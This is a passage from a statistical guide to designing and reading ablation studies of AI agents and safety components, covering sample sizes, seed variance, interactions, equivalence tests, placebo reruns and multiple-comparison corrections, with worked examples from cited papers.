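| Nothing | 2.13 |
| Skills extracted from past episodes | 1.02 |
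| Initial estimates supplied by a language model | 0.82 |
| Learning which tools to use | 0.43 |
| Learning which planner to use, and writing new ones | 0.41 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the two largest drops to a shortage of data. The agent has to spread its 208 episodes over six planners, or over 120 tool-stock pairs, and it loses more by exploring so many options than it gains from having them.

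This is plausible for those two components but doesn't fit the others as well. Initial estimates are supposed to reduce the need for exploration, so they should help most when data are scarce, yet they lowered the score by 1.31. Xu and colleagues attribute that drop to bias in the estimates. They attribute the drop from extracted skills to overfitting to the market conditions in training. More episodes might fix either problem, but only if they covered more varied conditions.

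In an earlier version of the same agent, removing the component that learns which tools to use lowered the score from 1.51 to 0.26, also over 208 episodes. So the component seems to have helped in one stack and hurt in another with the same amount of data. Between the two experiments, the researchers fixed bugs in how the agent assigns credit, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that the other components in the stack may matter as much as the horizon.

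Running the agent for two and four times as many training episodes would test whether the short horizon causes the harm. If it does, the harm should shrink as the number of episodes grows. Xu and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work.

The test is also short, with 28 episodes from one stretch of market history. The five seeds vary the agent's choices but not the market. If each episode gives one return and a year has 1,008 trading periods, the standard error of the yearly ratio is about √(1008/28) = 6. Agents tested on the same stretch share some of that error, so the differences between them are more reliable than the ratios themselves, but the agents could still rank differently on another stretch.

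### Tests that tell the cases apart

Before looking for interactions, the experimenter should check that every component runs in the full stack, and compare the new component with a sham. Liu tried something like a sham by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. Prompts with this padding scored about 0.03, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 for the real components, and he concludes that length doesn't cause the harm. But 0.03 is typical of stacks without tool use, so the padding seems to have replaced the tool instructions as well. A better test would have kept tool use on and padded only the rest of the prompt.

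Next, the experimenter holds the model and task fixed and adds the component to several stacks, including the one the developer plans to ship. If the effect is negative in all of them, with intervals that exclude zero, the component is probably harmful everywhere. If the effect varies, the experimenter has to check whether it varies by more than chance. To test whether the effect depends on the model or task, the experimenter keeps the stack fixed and changes one of them at a time.

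A common mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between two settings because it is significant in one and not in the other. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns cancer researchers against doing this with groups of patients, because each group is often too small to show an effect reliably. It recommends testing the difference between the effects directly.

In normal operation with the advisor, the guardrails' effects on the two models differ by 26 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 45, so the guardrails probably worked differently around the two models there. But this is the largest of the four differences in the table, and the average difference over all four situations is 9 points, with an interval of about −1 to +19.

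Even a real difference in a component's effect between models doesn't necessarily mean that it harms any of them. Medical statisticians call an interaction quantitative if a treatment helps every group but by different amounts, and qualitative if it helps one group but is useless or harmful in another. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps patients with either of two types of early breast cancer but helps those with one type more. If a safeguard similarly helps every model, a developer can leave it on for all of them.

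To show that an effect changes direction between two settings, an experimenter has to rule out that both effects point the same way. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes Gail and Simon's test for this. At the usual 5% level, one effect must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.645 below. The guardrails' benefit for GPT-5.4-mini is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, but their harm for Claude Haiku 4.5 is only 1.2, so the reversal is not significant at that level.

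Estimates with different signs don't by themselves show that a component helps some models and harms others. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), memory and context appeared to help two models and harm a third, but all three intervals included zero.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the guardrails are safe for Claude either. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, the common tests for a change of direction have little power. If the guardrails really raise attack success from 33% to 43%, an 80% chance of detecting the rise would require about 390 sessions with them and 390 without. That is more than five times as many as Lee and colleagues ran in each condition.

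## How many training runs does an ablation need?

Comparing one agent trained with a safety penalty to one trained without it, even over 1,000 episodes, shows little about the penalty, because changing the seed also produces a different agent. The developer has to train several agents each way and compare the groups.

### Why a training run counts as one observation

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a million observations. Because every packet shares one network layout and one seed, the researcher has only one observation, measured in great detail. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari's usual remedy is to reduce each run to a single number, such as its violation rate, and calculate averages and intervals from those numbers.

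A short calculation shows how much the mistake matters. Let σ² be the variance of a single episode's score, and let ρ be the share of that variance that comes from differences between agents. ρ is also the correlation between two episodes of the same agent. Testing an agent on m episodes averages out the luck of individual episodes but not the luck of its training, so the average over k agents has variance

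(σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

If every episode came from a separately trained agent, N episodes would give a variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent episodes that the data are worth:

N = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 10 agents tested on 100 episodes each, with a correlation of 0.1, N is 1,000 / 10.9, or about 92. Testing each agent on more episodes barely helps, because N cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 100 here. Training 100 agents and testing each on 10 episodes would raise N to about 526 with the same 1,000 episodes.

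Hamilton and colleagues' shield experiment had this design. If, without the shield, some of their agents always docked and others never did, ρ would be 1 and the 1,000 tests would give only as much information as ten independent tests.

Real data can show the same loss at a much lower correlation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a Lagrangian cost constraint, then added a reward bonus from an image model that scores how well each picture matches descriptions of safe driving. In the hardest of three settings, they trained ten agents with the bonus and ten without, and tested each on 50 episodes. The catastrophe rate, the share of episodes in which the cost exceeded four times its limit, was 31.6% without the bonus and 19.4% with it.

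Treating all 500 episodes in each group as independent would give a 95% interval of about 7 to 18 points for this reduction. Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole training runs and got a wider interval, 3.2 to 21.8 points. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.04 between episodes of the same agent. Even that small a correlation means that 500 episodes give only about as much precision as 165 independent ones.

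Whether to count episodes or training runs depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether a rule gate helps one finished agent, that agent's episodes are the right evidence, though the result may not hold for the next version. Episodes can also cluster by task. Five attempts at each of 20 tasks are not 100 independent attempts, because some tasks are harder than others.

### A formula for one effect

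Suppose an ablation compares n training runs with the component to n runs without it. Let s be the standard deviation of scores across runs that differ only in their random seed, and let d be the smallest effect worth detecting. The difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n).

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the experiment would detect it only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall short as to overshoot. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. So

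d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2s² (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With a spread of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point effect takes about 100. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The table uses the same spread and formula to show the smallest effect that a given number of runs can detect.

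| Runs per arm | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4 points |
| 5 | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points |
| 16 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |

The top rows are too optimistic, because an experimenter with so few runs also has to estimate s from them. The difficulty is easy to see in a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences from every other way of dividing the same runs into two groups. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run with the component beats every run without it, the one-sided p-value is 1/20. The two-sided p-value can't be below 0.10. Tetteh and Fleming point out this limit for their own three-seed comparisons.

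The experimenter can also partly reduce the spread s, because it includes luck in the evaluation as well as in training. Suppose the agents succeed in about 90% of episodes and the experimenter tests each on 100. Luck in the evaluation alone then produces a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the measured spread is 5 points, the true spread between agents is about 4, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. Testing each agent on thousands of episodes would therefore reduce the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point effect from 16 per arm to about 10, but more testing would not reduce it further.

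Krishnamachari recommends estimating the spread with a pilot of about ten runs, but that estimate is rough. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 5 points and the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 3.4 to 9.1 points, so detecting a 5-point effect could take anywhere from 8 to 52 runs per arm. It is safer to plan for a larger spread than the pilot shows. The effect d should be the smallest improvement that would justify keeping the component, not the effect seen in the pilot, which may be large by luck.

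Each outcome also needs its own calculation. In the driving study, the interval implies a spread in catastrophe rate of roughly 10.6 points between runs. With that spread, detecting a 12-point change takes about 12 runs per arm, close to the ten that Tetteh and Fleming used. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 70.

When several ablations are compared with the same full stack, the full stack should get more than an equal share of the runs because its score appears in every comparison. With five components and 96 runs, an equal split gives each of the six stacks 16 runs. If the full stack instead gets 31 of the 96 runs and the others get 13 each, every leave-one-out comparison is about as precise as it would be with 18 runs per stack.

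### Why interactions need more

An interaction compares four averages instead of two. Each average contributes a variance of s²/n, so the interaction has variance 4s²/n, twice that of a single effect. Detecting an interaction of size d therefore takes

n = 4s² (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs in each of the four cells. That is twice as many runs per cell as for a single effect, in twice as many cells, so four times as many in total. With a spread of 5 points, a 5-point effect takes 32 runs altogether and a 5-point interaction takes about 128. An interaction half that size takes four times more again, or about 500.

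An interaction can realistically be half the size of a component's own effect. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 points by itself but by only 2.5 points when another component is present. That loss could easily change the decision to keep it. An experiment with 16 runs per cell has a good chance of detecting the 5-point effect but only about a 17% chance of detecting the 2.5-point interaction. A non-significant interaction in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the effects are additive.

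Large factorial designs ease this problem because they use every run to estimate every interaction. In the design with all 32 combinations of five components and ten runs of each, any two components divide the 320 runs into four groups of 80. The design can then detect an interaction between them as small as about 3 points, averaged over the other three components. Like the average effect of a component, this average can hide an interaction that occurs only in certain stacks.

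Detecting an interaction takes far fewer training runs when one component shapes learning and the other acts only at run time. In the invented robot example, the developers train agents with and without the penalty P and add the shield H afterwards, so they can test every agent both with and without H. The difference between an agent's two results is the effect of H on that agent, and the developers compare this effect between the two groups. If it varies between agents with a standard deviation of 5 points, they can detect a 5-point interaction with 32 training runs (16 with P and 16 without) instead of 128.

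### How pairing can reduce the number of runs

Testing one agent with and without a shield is a paired comparison. An agent that happened to train well probably scores well in both tests, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of luck in training. Experimenters often try to get the same benefit for components that shape learning by training two agents from each seed, one with the component and one without it.

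How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the two scores in a pair. The number of pairs needed is

n = 2s² (1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

which is the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − r. If r is 0.5, a 5-point effect takes 8 pairs instead of 16. If r is zero, pairing saves nothing. It does little harm either, apart from making a very small experiment slightly less sensitive.

Setting the same seed in two programs doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. If a component added to the invented robot uses even one extra random number, every later number serves a different purpose, and the two versions soon face different people in different places.

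Krishnamachari's solution is to generate the outside events once for each seed and replay them to both variants, while each variant draws its internal random choices from a separate sequence. For the robot, the outside events would include the floor plan, the delivery orders and the starting positions. This technique, called common random numbers, works well for comparing finished agents. It can help less during training, because two agents that act differently soon visit different states and learn from different experience, even if the floor plans match.

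Running the same program twice with the same seed can produce two different agents. Graphics processors may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. A tiny difference early in training can change an action, and from then on the two agents learn from different experience.

### Reruns with the same seeds

To see how large such differences can be, Tetteh and Fleming retrained their cars with the image-based bonus, using the same configuration. On the hardest setting, four seeds appeared in both sets of runs, and the catastrophe rate for those seeds differed by 11.5 points between the sets. The reported benefit of the bonus was 12.2 points, so repeating the same training changed the result by almost as much as adding the bonus did.

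The evaluation is unlikely to be the cause, because it used fixed traffic and a new simulator for each episode, and repeated tests gave identical results. In training, however, the simulator drew traffic at random, regardless of the scenario's number.

This comparison casts less doubt on the bonus than it seems to. With a spread of 10.6 points between runs, the difference between two groups of four identical runs has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a gap of 11.5 isn't surprising. The benefit of 12.2 points comes from ten runs per arm and has a standard error of about 4.7. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise. The bonus also raised the catastrophe rate on the easiest setting from 14.0% to 32.7%, but that result comes from only three runs per arm.

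They repeated another experiment, on a simulated racing track, with the same five seeds and the same settings. The table gives the average cost per episode over the last ten stages of training. The limit was 25.

| Seed | First training | Second training |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |

Seed 456 produced the agent with the highest cost in the first set and the lowest in the second. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.4 over the last ten stages of training and about +0.7 over the final stage alone. With five pairs, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so these data give no good reason to think pairing by seed would have helped. The agents in these pairs had identical components, and two agents with different components would probably have even less in common.

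An experimenter who plans to pair runs should therefore estimate r from pilot runs and, if it is near zero, plan as many runs as independent arms would need.

### Zero out of 14

Too few runs can also make an effective method look useless. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) studied a language-model agent with 35 billion parameters that operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. On a copy of a job site, the agent never switched on the filter for remote work because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. Sahu and Pandey tried to correct this with further training, in which a second model supplied the right click.

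In an early draft of the paper, Sahu and Pandey reported 0 successes out of 14 over four attempts at such training and concluded that training couldn't fix this kind of error. They withdrew that claim after repeating one of the training methods with five seeds and testing each resulting agent on 21 new screenshots where the click was the right action. The five agents clicked correctly on 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 of the screenshots, compared with 0.05 before training.

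The five runs show that training can work, but they only partly explain the original result of zero. On the screenshots used in training, the same method averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a complete failure there would be unusual. Some of the early failures also came from other training methods. Sahu and Pandey infer that those runs were unlucky too, but did not replicate them in the same way.

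To find out where the variation comes from, they collected three separate batches of training data for each of three errors and trained agents on each batch with eight seeds. For the filter error, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was explained by neither. They attribute this unexplained variance to differences between repeated runs, which fits their finding that the same configuration scored 0.05 in one training run and 0.86 in the next. But they appear to have trained only once for each pairing of batch and seed, so the unexplained variance may also include the effect of some seeds suiting one batch and not another.

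So changing only the seed can miss most of the variation. If a batch accounts for 48% of the variance, two agents trained on that batch have a correlation of about 0.48, and the clustering formula applies again, with batches in place of agents. Eight runs on one batch are then worth

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.48) ≈ 1.8

independent runs. The estimate of 48% rests on only three batches, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the experimenter should still repeat every step that someone else would have to repeat to use the method, including the collection of data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent collects new data in every training run, so this happens automatically. It doesn't happen when researchers fine-tune a language model several times on one saved dataset.

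In a test with ten runs, the results for the filter error also seemed to fall into two groups, with about 60% of runs near 0.80 and 40% near 0.09. (The evidence for two groups is suggestive, with p = 0.07.) An average of 0.5 would then describe hardly any of the agents. Three of the ten runs scored below 0.10. If the true chance of such a failure is 30%, all of the runs in an experiment avoid it with probability

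- 34% with three runs
- 17% with five runs
- 3% with ten runs

An experimenter with three runs therefore has about a one in three chance of seeing no failures and reporting a small spread. This matters for a safety component because the developer may care more about how often training produces an unsafe agent than about the average agent. Reporting every run's score, or at least the worst one, requires no extra runs.

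### From Henderson to the argument over hundreds of seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. In the same year, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer brought the kind of sample-size calculation used above to deep reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?*.

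*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains how to report results honestly when, as is often the case, researchers can do only a few training runs. It recommends intervals instead of single numbers, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Ignoring the top and bottom quarters makes the average more stable, but in a safety ablation the worst quarter may contain the agents that matter, so the interquartile mean shouldn't be the only summary.

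Researchers still disagree about how many runs are enough. In a 2024 position paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, Jordan, White and colleagues argued that it may take hundreds of seeds to rank algorithms reliably, more than most researchers can pay for. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *CRAX*, which introduces a set of simulated safety tasks that run fast enough on a graphics processor to allow many repetitions. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of eight tasks, and measured how the 95% interval around an algorithm's average score narrows as seeds are added.

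| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The figures are averages over tasks and algorithms, and cover both reward and safety cost. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that gains beyond five seeds are small on most tasks, and use ten for their main results. But with ten seeds, the half-width is about 5% on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest. Some tasks stay near 30% even with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

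Both views can be right, because they answer different questions. An interval around one algorithm's score shows roughly how good the algorithm is. A ranking requires telling apart algorithms that may be nearly equal. If the CRAX intervals are ordinary t-intervals, a half-width of 22% with five seeds implies a spread of about 18% of the average between runs. The sample-size formula then gives the number of runs needed to distinguish two algorithms:

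| True difference between the two scores | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 12 |
| 10% | about 50 |
| 5% | about 200 |

Ranking all eight algorithms requires 28 comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many tests roughly doubles these numbers. So five seeds can be enough to show that one algorithm has a far lower cost than another, but ranking close competitors takes hundreds.

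Calling the gains beyond five seeds "small" is also debatable. For ordinary t-intervals with the same spread, going from five seeds to 20 would narrow the interval's half-width from 22% to about 8%. That takes four times as much computing, but it could easily settle whether a component helps.

An ablation is often closer to the harder question of telling similar systems apart, since its two arms differ by only one component. In an extreme example, Sahu and Pandey calculate that with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, distinguishing two kinds of correction whose success rates differ by 18 points takes about 46 runs of each. They also estimate that if another team's results varied as much as theirs, a comparison of single runs would get the direction of that team's published 7.7-point improvement wrong 33% to 44% of the time. Detecting an improvement of that size with 80% probability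 would take about 240 runs per arm. By the same calculation, five runs are enough to show that training works at all, because that only requires telling a success rate of 50% or more from one near zero.

More runs can't correct a biased comparison. On one CRAX task, changing a single setting that limits how far the policy moves in each update raised the rewards of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. Running twenty seeds at the old setting would only have measured the wrong ranking more precisely. More runs correct a ranking only when the error comes from too few seeds, as with the stack of agent components that ranked third on one seed and last over ten.

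The number of runs developers can do depends mostly on the simulator. On one CRAX task, a training run of 500 million steps takes about 13 minutes on a single high-end processor, so an ablation with 100 runs per arm would take less than two days. In the driving study, a run on the hardest setting took about five hours. Seventy runs per arm, enough to detect a 5-point change in the catastrophe rate, would take about 735 hours of processor time. That is a lot of computing, but it is less than a fifth of the 4,222 hours that Tetteh and Fleming used for training in total, mostly for comparisons with five or fewer runs per arm.

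## Which conclusions do small ablation tables not support?

Few developers can afford hundreds of training runs, so many ablation tables base each row on only three or five. Such a table can still be useful, but readers often draw conclusions it doesn't support.

### No violations in 100 episodes

Suppose an agent breaks a safety constraint with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

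p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3%, so the agent could still break the constraint once in every 33 episodes. Lowering the limit below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

The comparison with an agent that lacks the component is weak too. If the agent without it commits 3 violations in 100 episodes and the agent with it commits none, the two-sided p-value is about 0.25. The first agent would need at least 6 violations for the difference to be significant. When both rates are low, the numbers grow quickly. An 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes

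(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

independent episodes per arm, and more if many of them come from the same agent.

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a corrector for a simulated robot. A monitor checks whether the robot has stalled, and when it fires, a small trained network takes control for 40 steps. In a test without the corrector, the monitor missed none of 208 failures, and they give an upper limit of 2% for its miss rate. Those failures came from four tasks, so the limit for any single task is higher, about 6% for a task with a quarter of the failures. The monitor also fired in 18% of successful episodes, which matters because a monitor that fired in every episode would also miss no failures.

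A proof can support a stronger safety claim than a count of safe episodes can. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot take an action only if a backup controller could still bring it afterwards to a region already proved safe. They report 100% safety on two simulated tasks, and their guarantee doesn't depend on the number of episodes. But it assumes that the robot's dynamics are known exactly and that the controller acts often enough. If a real robot doesn't meet these assumptions, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the evidence for its safety is again only a count of safe episodes.

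### One bad agent behind a good average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten trained agents run 100 episodes each and violate a safety constraint in 20 of the 1,000 episodes. The pooled safety rate is 98% whether each agent committed two violations or one agent committed all 20. In the second case, a developer who deploys one of the ten at random has a 10% chance of picking the agent that breaks the constraint in a fifth of its episodes.

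The worst single agent's rate should therefore appear next to the pooled rate. A perfect pooled score, like the one Yun and colleagues report, rules out a bad agent among those tested, but with any lower pooled rate there could be one.

An average can improve while the worst agent gets much worse. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the versions that train better agents. On a simulated door-opening task, the average return across three agents rose from 2,906 with the original algorithm to 3,100 with the rewritten one, but the lowest return fell from 1,652 to 381. These are task scores, but violation rates could behave the same way.

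The worst agent's rate can mislead, because bad luck partly determines which agent ranks worst. If all ten invented agents had a true violation rate of 2%, the worst would still commit between four and five violations on average. Testing that agent again on new episodes shows whether it is really worse than the others.

### A difference that is not significant

Suppose an experimenter trains agents with and without a component from each of five seeds, and the agent with the component wins every time. A sign-flip test calculates how often chance would produce a result this extreme. If the component does nothing, each of the five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Only two of them (five wins or five losses) are as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

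This experiment has too few pairs for any effect, however large, to reach the 5% significance level. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.031, and only if all six agreed.

Li and colleagues compared their full search method with five reduced versions on eight pairs of task and learning algorithm. The full method had the highest average score, by 0.026 to 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the p-values ran from 0.20 to 0.38. They say that eight pairs give little power to detect effects of this size, and treat the result as directional. On a simulated lunar landing task, the full method scored 0.752 and one reduced version scored 0.465. With three runs of each, the lowest one-sided p-value their test could produce was 0.125.

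The removed parts may well matter, but the full method's five wins out of five are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because all five comparisons use the same runs of the full method. One reduced version, which trained every candidate algorithm in full, had the best score on four of the eight combinations.

Some tasks can't show whether a component matters, because even an agent that fails scores almost as well as one that succeeds. On MountainCar, where an agent has to drive a weak car up a hill, an agent that never reaches the top gets 0.908 under Li and colleagues' scoring. All six versions of the method scored between 0.908 and 0.959. An experimenter can catch this problem early by including a variant that is bound to do badly, such as an agent that acts at random, and checking whether the score drops by more than a little.

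### Showing that an effect is small

To conclude that a component makes little difference, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The agents with and without the component then count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. (The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each edge of the margin.)

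Small experiments have trouble passing an equivalence test. With five runs per arm and a spread of 5 percentage points between runs, the interval extends about 5.9 points to either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a margin of ±5 points even if the measured difference is exactly zero.

On a task where a robot hits a block with a hammer, Sheng and colleagues' trained corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 points. A simple script that moves the robot back to an earlier position at a fixed time raised it by 15.3 points. The two final success rates passed the equivalence test, because the 90% interval for their difference, −2.6 to +4.0 points, was within the ±5-point margin.

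But the two sets of runs took place at different times, which matters because the uncorrected robot's success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points when Sheng and colleagues launched the same test eleven times with identical code. They therefore also compared each method's gain over its own uncorrected runs, and the interval for that comparison went outside the margin. When the two comparisons disagree, they accept the weaker conclusion, so they report that they detected no difference and don't claim equivalence.

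Passing the equivalence test doesn't mean that the effect is zero. In a separate ablation, replacing the monitor with a timer lowered average success by 2.2 points. The 90% interval excluded zero but lay inside the 5-point margin, so the timer was probably slightly worse but still counted as equivalent. That margin is fairly loose, since 5 points is 37% of the corrector's benefit on the hammer task.

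A loss of 2 points may be acceptable for deliveries but not for injuries, so a safety ablation needs a separate margin, the largest acceptable loss, for each outcome. A developer who wants to remove a safeguard only has to rule out an increase in harm larger than the margin, which requires just one of the two one-sided tests used to show equivalence.

### Rescues that would have happened anyway

An engineer might take 40 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, rerun them with a new gate, and find that 25 now go well. If the agent acts partly at random, some of those episodes would have gone well on a second try without the gate, so the result doesn't show that the gate fixed all 25.

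Sheng and colleagues measured this with a placebo, which was a second run from the same starting scene with no corrector. On the hammer task, they compared the original episodes with the corrected ones and with the placebo:

| Second run | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrector | 63.5% | 29.1% |
| Placebo | 43.2% | 36.8% |

About two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. On another task, rotating a QR code, the corrector turned 40.7% of failures into successes and the placebo turned 43.3%. Without the placebo, 40.7% might have looked like a useful rescue rate.

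The placebo doesn't change the estimate of the overall gain. The uncorrected robot succeeded in 54% of the hammer episodes and failed in 46%, so the net changes in success are

corrector: 0.635 × 46 − 0.291 × 54 ≈ +13.5 points

placebo: 0.432 × 46 − 0.368 × 54 ≈ 0 points

Repeating all the episodes, including the successful ones, therefore gives the right total without a placebo. The mistake comes from repeating only the failures or reporting only the rescues.

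### Naming the most important component

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) tested whether their ablation table supports the common reading that the component whose removal lowers the score most is the most important. Their agent plans machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. They removed four general components, none of them a safeguard, and scored the papers from 1 to 10 on ten tasks with each of three Claude models.

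| Component removed | Average drop | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Saved record of the research | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Separate controller | 1.12 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Reflection on failures | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

All four average drops were statistically significant. It would be easy to conclude that reflection matters least, but that is a claim about the difference between two drops. If a and b are the scores of the agent without component A and without component B, the full agent's score cancels out:

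(full − a) − (full − b) = b − a

Ranking two components means comparing two agents that each lack one component, and these may be much more alike than either is to the full agent. The largest gap between two components' average drops was 0.27. The smallest p-value among the six comparisons was 0.17, even before correcting for multiple tests. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.27 would require roughly four times as many combinations of model and task as the 30 tested.

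The ranking of components also depends on the model. Removing the controller did the most damage with Sonnet 4.5 and the least with Sonnet 4.6. Woo and colleagues conclude that every component contributes but that the data can't rank them. Removing some component will always cause the largest drop, even if all of them are equally useful. A developer who has to choose between two components should directly compare the agent without one to the agent without the other, with enough runs to tell them apart.

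### Twenty tests and one success

If an experimenter tests 20 useless components at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An experimenter who tests one useless component on 20 independent measures has the same chance of at least one false positive. Measures usually overlap, which lowers that chance, but a single significant result among 20 is still weak evidence.

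The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. (An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it or higher than 1.) Woo and colleagues used it for their four removals:

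- tools: below 0.001, and still below 0.001 after multiplying by 4
- controller: 0.001 × 3 = 0.003
- saved record: 0.002 × 2 = 0.004
- reflection: 0.007 × 1 = 0.007

All four p-values stay below 0.05. The smallest p-value among the six comparisons between drops is 0.169. Multiplying it by 6 gives more than 1, so all six adjusted values are capped at 1.

Sheng and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that several of their marginal ablation results would lose significance if they had. Their component table covers eight variants on three tasks, and five of the 24 single-task intervals exclude zero, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of those five effects are probably real, but judging by the intervals, none would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 24. The 13.5-point gain on the hammer task, which is not one of the five, would easily survive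 that correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small experiments even weaker. With 20 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0025, which a sign-flip test can't reach with fewer than ten pairs. It is usually better to test only one or two main outcomes, named before the experiment, and treat the rest as suggestions for later work.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. In safety research, missing a real rise in violations may be much worse than investigating a false one. If a component appears harmful on a secondary measure, it makes sense to test that measure again on new runs, whether or not the result remains significant after correction.

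### Picking a checkpoint or a seed

Researchers often save several checkpoints during a training run and report the best. Luck inflates that checkpoint's score, as it does when they pick the best of many stacks.

Picking the best checkpoint in both arms doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. Suppose that a component leaves the average score unchanged but makes training less stable, so that the standard deviation of scores across checkpoints is 6 points with the component and 2 without it. If the scores vary independently, picking the best of ten checkpoints adds about 9 points to the score with the component and 3 to the score without it. The component then appears to help by about 6 points, although it has only made training less stable.

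Picking among seeds or candidate agents has the same effect. Li and colleagues chose each rewritten algorithm because it scored best among the finalists. When they trained agents again with the chosen algorithms for their PPO and DQN tasks, scores fell on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071. They rightly report the new scores.

Adding seeds only where a result looks doubtful can also bias a table. On MountainCar, the rewritten algorithm had an average return of −178.6 in a first test with three seeds, because two of the three agents failed. Li and colleagues then ran both the old and the rewritten algorithm with ten seeds, and the rewritten one averaged −144.9, which is a better estimate. But they kept three seeds for a task of picking up and placing an object, where the rewritten algorithm's agents scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The table lists this result as a 141-fold improvement, although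 one agent accounts for nearly all of it. Li and colleagues warn readers about this row and publish the separate scores.

As with stacks, the remedy is to choose on some seeds and episodes and report results on others. Sheng and colleagues chose their corrector's training seed on development scenes, but another seed did better on the test scenes. Their average gain over four tasks also fell from 6.9 points in development to 3.9 in the test. An experimenter can avoid choosing by always reporting the final checkpoint, or the average of the last few.

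### Tasks that a component should not affect

Removing a component can accidentally break something else. A negative control helps detect this by repeating the removal on tasks where the component should make no difference. If the score drops there too, part of the measured effect comes from something other than the component's intended function.

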